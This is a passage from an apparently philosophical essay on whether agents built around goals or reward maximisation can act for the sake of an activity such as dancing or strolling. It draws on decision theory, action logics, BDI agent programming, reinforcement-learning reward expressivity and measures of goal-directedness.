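However, the model conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle that improving a possible prize never makes a gamble worse. Suppose $100 for certain is worth 100 to someone who dislikes risk, but as prizes in a gamble $100 is worth 95 and $101 is worth 96. A ticket that pays $101 with a 1% chance and otherwise $100 is worth 0.01 × 96 + 0.99 × 95 = 95.01. She would rather have the $100, although the ticket can't pay her less. Whenever u is lower than v, we can construct a ticket like this by making the chance of the better prize small enough. When u is higher than v, we can construct one that she prefers although it may pay her slightly less. Diecidue and colleagues prove that only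 a model in which u and v agree avoids both problems, and such a model has no utility of gambling.

They point out that some casino gamblers do violate the principle. A roulette player may bet the same stake on odd and on even. He breaks even unless the ball lands on zero, which counts as neither, in which case he loses both stakes. If he enjoys a spin as much as winning one dollar, placing a dollar on each is worth 1 − 2/37 dollars to him, or about 95 cents, while not betting is worth nothing.

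The model can also be falsified, which is a point in its favour. It implies that people obey expected utility theory whenever both options are risky, and the authors mention departures from the theory in such choices. They also expect people to notice when one option is plainly better. Someone might then choose the ticket over the $100 in a direct comparison, even though she prefers the $100 to some third gamble and that gamble to the ticket.

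Whether the roulette player is irrational depends on what we count as his outcome. If only the money counts, he has risked a loss with no chance of a gain. But if "broke even after an exciting spin" is a different outcome from "kept my money in my pocket", he gets some excitement for an average of about five cents and hasn't violated dominance. Broome's rule allows that distinction if excitement is a good reason to prefer the spin. It seems to be one when the stakes are a dollar each, but we would probably doubt it if he bet his house on odd and his brother's house on even.

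## Can agents built to reach goals or maximise reward act for the sake of acting?

An economist can account for the excitement of a roulette spin by including it in the description of the outcome. Designers of artificial agents, or of logics for reasoning about agents, must decide in advance what kind of thing a goal can be. Many define a goal as a state of the world for the agent to bring about, which makes it hard to model a person who is dancing for its own sake.

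### Bringing about and seeing to it

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright held that to act is to interfere with the course of nature. In *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022) explain that his account of an act involves three states: the one the agent starts in, the one that results from her act, and the one that would have resulted if she had not acted. This gives four basic kinds of act.

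| Kind of act | At the start | If she acts | If she doesn't | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing | Out | Burning | Out | Lighting the fire |
| Destroying | Burning | Out | Burning | Putting it out |
| Suppressing | Out | Out | Burning | Stopping it from catching |
| Preserving | Burning | Burning | Out | Feeding it |

On von Wright's account, a woman who gets up to dance produces the state of affairs that she is dancing, and she preserves it by carrying on. But she can preserve that state only by dancing, whereas feeding a fire is distinct from the fire's burning, and a neighbour could add the log instead. Von Wright's states are also momentary, and even one step of a waltz takes longer than a moment.

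Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed a logic of "seeing to it that", or stit. At any moment an agent has several choices, and each choice allows several outcomes. Under the truth condition in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013), an agent sees to it that *p* if *p* is true in every outcome her choice allows. In an example from *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021), an agent sees to it that the apartment door is closed. If she pushes it until it latches, it will be closed whatever the wind does.

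To express "she is dancing" as an action in stit logic, we have to write "she sees to it that she is dancing". This clumsy paraphrase seems true, because she could have sat down, and her choice to dance guarantees that she is dancing. But her choice also guarantees that the floorboards creak. The logic treats the two facts alike, so we can't use it to identify which of them she is dancing for. A defender can fairly answer that stit is a logic of what agents control, not of what they aim at. In that case, the paraphrase doesn't support the claim that every action aims at an end-state.

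Van Berkel and his colleagues want to represent purposes, so their logic names actions as well as results. An action is an instrument for a purpose, and the agent judges from experience how good an instrument it is. She may have found, for example, that a knife opens parcels but sometimes damages the contents, and that scissors are better. If we treat dancing as an instrument for the purpose that she is dancing, it has never failed and nothing could be better. She can know this without any experience, which suggests that we haven't described a means.

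### Goals to achieve, maintain and perform

Programmers have been more willing to let a goal be an activity. Many build agents on the BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) model, a relative of the belief-desire model. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains that such agents commonly have beliefs, goals, and plans that determine how they act on those beliefs and goals.

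*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* distinguishes a goal-to-be, which is a state, from a goal-to-do, which is an action or plan. According to *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017), a goal in the languages AgentSpeak(L) and 3APL represents a desire to perform an action, whereas in the language GOAL it represents a state to bring about. One sample GOAL program gives an agent the goals of holding a fork in its left hand and a fork in its right.

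Some goals-to-be are states the agent has to maintain. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) mentions a Mars robot that must always keep its fuel above a certain level. With a reactive goal, the robot refuels once the level has dropped too far, while with a proactive goal it also avoids trips that would use too much fuel. Most BDI systems support only reactive goals of this kind.

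| Type of goal | What the programmer specifies | When it counts as done | For a dancing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve | A condition to make true | When the agent believes the condition holds | Be in the middle of the floor |
| Maintain | A condition to keep true | Never, unless the programmer adds an ending | Keep the battery above 20% |
| Perform | An activity, with one or more plans for it | When a plan for it has run | Dance a waltz |

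The language Jadex offers perform goals, which have no target condition. The agent picks one of the plans for the activity and runs it. The goal is met if the plan runs to its end, whatever state the world is then in, and fails if no plan can run. Suppose a robot has a perform goal of dancing a waltz. If someone carries it to the spot where the waltz would have ended, it still has to dance, whereas an achieve goal of being at that spot would already be met.

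This fits a waltz with a fixed number of bars better than it fits a stroll. A plan for strolling either has a last step, which makes the stroll telic, or loops forever, so that the goal never counts as achieved even though the robot has been strolling. A designer could instead give the robot the goal of maintaining the condition "I am strolling", but if that goal is reactive, the robot acts on it only when it detects that it has stopped strolling.

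A perform goal also sets no standard beyond carrying out the plan. If the music stops and the robot keeps turning in silence, it has still carried out its plan and so met the goal. A blues singer looking for the right way to sing a line could not write the plan beforehand.

### Dancing for a reward

In reinforcement learning, the agent has no list of goals and learns from numbers. At each step the environment is in some *state*, such as the robot's position on the floor. The agent takes an *action*, receives a number called a *reward*, and finds itself in a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

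return = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward counts 90% as much when it comes one step later, and 81% as much two steps later.

Some tasks end, such as a game of chess, and the sum of rewards stops there. Others, such as keeping a room warm, go on indefinitely. An agent that earned the same positive reward *r* at every step of an endless task would have an infinite return without a discount, and a return of *r*/(1 − γ) with one.

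*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of reward function. A function on *states* could reward the woman leaving the library for being at home, but it would reward her just as much if she took a taxi. A function on *state-action pairs* could reward her for walking. A function on *transitions* could reward her for getting from the bridge to her door on foot. All three are *Markov*, meaning they depend only on the latest step, not on earlier history.

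A reward function can easily reward an agent for doing something. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends dancing, and can dance forever. It can also go to a goal, which gives an immediate reward of 8 and ends the task. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, dancing is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the robot dances. If γ is 0.8, dancing is worth 5, so the robot goes to the goal. The two options are equally good when γ is 0.875.

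Now suppose there is a better dance floor, where each step of dancing gives a reward of 2. Getting there takes the robot one step, which gives no reward. With γ at 0.9, moving there and then dancing forever is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Dance here for ever | 10 | 5 |
| Go to the goal | 8 | 8 |
| Idle for one step, then dance on the better floor | 18 | 8 |

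At a discount of 0.9, the robot therefore stops dancing to get more out of dancing later. It prefers this to dancing where it is at any discount above 0.5, but to going to the goal only at a discount above 0.8. If each better floor led, after one more idle step, to another with twice the reward, then waiting *n* steps would be worth 10 × 1.8ⁿ, or 32.4 after two steps and 58.3 after three. If there were no last floor, waiting longer would always be better, and a robot that always waited would never dance. In practice a model has a finite number of states and so a highest reward, and the robot would start to dance when it ran out of better floors.

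### Is the robot dancing for the sake of dancing?

A robot rewarded for dancing seems to pass the test of being offered the result without the action. It gets no reward if another robot dances in its place, or if someone moves it to where its dance would have taken it. It also isn't trying to reach an end-state, since every step brings the same reward and none of them completes anything.

The fact that the robot stops dancing to reach a better floor doesn't show otherwise. A woman who loves dancing may sit out a song to mend her shoe. But if she sat out every song because the next hall might be better, we would suspect that she had lost sight of what is good about dancing. Setiya argued that we have what we want from atelic activities while we are engaged in them. But the present step supplies only 1 of the robot's return of 10, and the other 9 come from steps it hasn't danced yet. If we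 set γ to 0, only the present step counts and the robot won't idle, but it will also leave the dance floor for anything that gives a reward of 1.01.

A more serious doubt is whether the robot is pursuing dancing or reward. If its programmer rewarded it for standing still instead, it would learn to stand still. This does little to show that it was pursuing reward, since a woman who came to love standing still and no longer cared for dancing would also stop dancing. The programmer has changed what the robot values rather than offering it a substitute for dancing.

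We could instead leave the reward for dancing as it is and add a button that gives the robot a reward of 1.1 for each step spent pressing it. The robot will press the button. If its rewards measure how much it values each activity, then it values pressing the button slightly more than dancing. If its rewards are something it is trying to get, then dancing was only a means to them. The calculation is the same in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the reward function as something the user defines to encourage the behaviour she wants. On this third interpretation, the rewards would reflect what the *user* wanted, and we would have to look inside the robot to find out whether it represents reward at all.

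### Dance in one room and rest in the other

Many researchers accept the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Abel and colleagues proved that a designer who knows which policies she would accept can't always find a Markov reward that makes just those policies best.

Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent has to take each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose a robot alternates between a hall and a kitchen, spending one step in each. In each room it either dances or rests. Its designer wants it to dance in one room and rest in the other, but doesn't mind which room it dances in.

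The rewards in the hall are *h* for dancing and *h*′ for resting, and those in the kitchen are *k* and *k*′. If the robot starts in the hall, the value of each policy is the sum of its hall reward and γ times its kitchen reward, and this sum is multiplied by a factor that is the same for all four policies.

| Policy | Value, leaving out the common factor | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Dance in the hall, rest in the kitchen | *h* + γ*k*′ | Yes |
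| Rest in the hall, dance in the kitchen | *h*′ + γ*k* | Yes |
| Dance in both | *h* + γ*k* | No |
| Rest in both | *h*′ + γ*k*′ | No |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to *h* + *h*′ + γ*k* + γ*k*′, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. So the designer can't choose rewards that make both acceptable policies worth more than both unacceptable ones. The same problem arises if a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A walker may well want to keep going straight without caring where she is heading.

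Sets of acceptable policies with no suitable reward are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets in small environments for each setting they tried, and under nearly all settings some sets had no suitable reward. Sets of very different policies were harder to capture with a reward. They also found an efficient method that either produces a suitable reward or reports that there is none.

In their other example, the designer accepts only a policy that would take a certain action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can favour that policy, because the agent never receives any reward for the action. People also care about what they would do in situations that never arise. A man may want to be someone who would sit with his friend if she fell ill, even if she never does.

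### When is reward enough?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of someone's goals for a Markov reward to represent them. They treat goals as preferences among histories, where a history lists the agent's observations and actions in order. Someone can therefore prefer one history to another because of how she acted in it. The first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth:

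1. **Completeness.** Given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity.** Her preferences don't go round in a circle.
3. **Independence.** If she prefers a waltz to a tango, she also prefers a 30% chance of a waltz to a 30% chance of a tango, as long as the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases.
4. **Continuity.** If she ranks a waltz above a tango and a tango above a polka, some gamble between the waltz and the polka is exactly as good as the tango.
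5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two futures may shrink the difference in value between them, but may not reverse it.

They proved that someone's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if we can calculate the utility of a history one step at a time:

u(*t* followed by *h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) × u(*h*)

Here *t* is the first step, *h* is the rest of the history, and the discount γ(*t*) may differ from step to step, so the result covers both tasks that end and tasks that don't.

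The robot with two rooms violates the fifth axiom. If it has danced in the hall, its designer would rather it rested in the kitchen, and if it has rested in the hall, she would rather it danced in the kitchen. The daughter who promised her father a pear tree may violate it too. Planting a tree is hard work, and without the promise she would rather not do it, but promising reverses her preference between the same two futures.

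One can repair such cases by adding to the state. The daughter presumably remembers her promise as she digs. If we count that memory as part of what she observes, digging with it is a different step from digging without it, and can have its own reward. The robot would likewise need to remember what it did in the hall. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms are enough if rewards can depend on the whole history, but the agent may then need to remember all of it. So a reward can represent an act that someone does because of the past, if her present state includes the parts of the past that matter to her.

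Their formalism also excludes the man who wants to be someone who *would* sit with his friend if she fell ill. If she never does, a loyal policy and a disloyal one can lead to identical histories, and the formalism assumes that nobody prefers one policy to another when both lead to the same history. That assumption is reasonable for training a robot but less so when someone is choosing a friend.

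The more familiar axioms also rule out some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a reward can't encode a goal that involves incomparable values. A woman may think that neither a life of dancing nor a life of medicine is better, but if a slightly better dancing career wouldn't settle the matter, she isn't indifferent between them either, and her preferences violate completeness. Bowling and colleagues show that people who want to maximise one thing while keeping the average of another above some limit can violate independence and continuity.

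Later papers examine particular limits more closely. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One modal task might be to keep dancing while always being free to leave. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and orders them by how much they can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) cautions that expressiveness is only one question to ask about them, and that the history of rewards has had more to do with what they make easy to compute.

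### Measuring goal-directedness

These results concern which goals a designer can give an agent. An observer, by contrast, sees what an agent does and wants to know whether it has a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it, and they measure how much it helps.

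In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The observer supposes that the mouse is trying to get cheese with some degree of competence, and makes the most random prediction that is consistent with that competence. Here her best prediction is that the mouse will go towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. She then compares the average logarithm of the probability she gave to what the mouse did with the figure for a blind guess:

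(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

The measure gives strollers a low score. Suppose a woman comes to a crossing where she can take any of four paths or sit on a bench. She only wants to keep strolling, so she picks a path at random. We can predict that she won't sit down, but not which path she will take, and her score is ln 5 − ln 4 = 0.22. A man walking home, with only one right path, scores ln 5 = 1.61. Both get exactly what they want at every crossing. MacDermott and colleagues found something similar when they enlarged the goal region on a grid. The agent's score for its actual reward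 function fell, because more policies did well by it and success was weaker evidence of a goal. They say that their measure captures evidence of goal-directedness, and that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean there is no goal.

The score also depends on which variables the observer considers. If they include the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score, because the observer can suppose that its goal is to do just that. To avoid this trivial result, MacDermott and colleagues let the observer leave out the actions and consider only other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. This makes sense for a mouse and some cheese, but a woman who dances on the spot and affects nothing the observer is measuring will score 0, since on this measure a system can't be goal-directed towards something it doesn't influence.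 The observer can therefore count dancing as a goal only by counting every other regular behaviour as one too.

As a compromise, the observer could treat the position of the dancer's feet as part of the world that the dancer's decisions affect. The dance would then be a pattern of results, and the observer could measure how well the dancer produces it. But the observer chooses whether to count the feet as part of the dancer or part of the world.

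### Does agency depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so a mouse that collects black holes would behave just like one that wanders at random. They also ask how finely we should describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in a simple maze all three goals lead it along the same route. Someone watching the dancer would likewise find it hard to tell whether she wants to dance, to move to music or to be in the same room as the band.

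The problem of description is serious, but more observations can reduce it. We could turn off the music, or ask the band to play in the garden, and see whether she still dances. Rajcic and Søgaard would reply that there are always further ways to divide up a goal. That is true, but we don't usually need to know what she would do in far-fetched circumstances.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a broader argument. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in order to pursue that goal. They argue that we can decide whether a system meets any of these conditions only relative to a frame of reference that we have chosen:

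- **Boundary.** A person with a stick may include the stick, depending on what she is doing.
- **Source.** Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which causal variables we use.
- **Goal.** We can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, so we need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
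- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy adapts if we count any change in what it does from one state to another, but not if we count only changes to the policy itself.

This shows that we need to choose a frame, but not that every frame is equally good. Saying that a working thermostat aims at 20° helps us predict what it will do when someone opens a window, whereas saying that a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to the explanation from gravity. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* suggests predictive or explanatory power as one way to choose, though it calls the choice of a reference point arbitrary. With people we have another guide, because we can ask them what they are doing and why. The dancer may deceive herself about the answer, but she isn't choosing a frame from outside, as an observer of a thermostat does.

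Work from 2026 has continued to look for better evidence than outward behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because the behaviour then becomes the criterion for agency. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the language model GPT-OSS-20B, which they asked to move to a goal square on a grid, one step at a time.

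When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

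The model was trained on a great deal of text in which keys open doors, and it may pick up a key because keys are usually worth having. This seems more likely than the model collecting keys for their own sake, but its behaviour alone can't rule that out. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained separate programs to extract information from the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. A similar method might reveal whether the model represents a door when it moves towards a useless key.

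Some of the new definitions leave little room for aimless activity. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) ranks systems by how much purpose they have. The lowest level is for systems that represent no goal and only react. If only results counted as goals, the stroller would be wrongly placed there, since she isn't reacting to anything. She could be placed higher if strolling itself counted as a goal, because she keeps strolling despite possible distractions.

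*A Matter of Time* (2026) comes closer to describing an activity that is its own end. It contrasts a machine, whose goal an outsider usually specifies in advance, with a living thing, whose most basic goal is to become and remain a viable whole. A living thing doesn't finish doing this while it is alive, so the goal is an infinite end, like health. But it is too general to explain why someone dances when she could stay just as healthy by swimming. The paper also argues that keeping oneself going isn't yet full agency, which requires an organism to adjust what it does in light of what hasn't happened yet.

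### Does any behaviour maximise something?

In one sense they can. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a simple way to construct a reward function for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The reward is +1 when the agent does what the policy requires and −1 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy then maximises its reward, whether the policy is to dance beautifully or to walk into chairs. Setting every reward to 0 is even simpler, since everything the agent could do then earns the same reward.

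This is consistent with the proof about the two rooms. A robot that dances in the hall and rests in the kitchen maximises a reward function that rewards doing so, and we can write another for a robot that does the reverse. But no single Markov reward on those two states ranks both of these policies above always dancing and always resting. So any fixed policy maximises some reward, but a person's preferences among policies may not fit any reward.

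The recipe can't help us predict what an agent will do, because we have to know the policy before we can write the reward. Bowling and colleagues have a related worry that if behaviour defined goals, an intelligent agent would have nothing to work out and would only have to carry out the policy that defines its goal.

A reward that we fix in advance can turn out to be wrong. Suppose we think a dancer gets a reward of 1 for each step where she is, 2 for each step on a better floor, and 8 once for going to the goal. She could reach the better floor by idling for one step, but she keeps dancing where she is. Only a discount factor above 0.875 would explain why she ignores the goal, and only one below 0.5 would explain why she doesn't move to the better floor. No discount factor meets both conditions, so she isn't maximising that reward.

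We could add a penalty for breaking off in the middle of a dance. With γ at 0.9, any penalty above 8 would make staying better than leaving for the other floor. We can test this by checking whether she would happily leave between dances, as the penalty implies.
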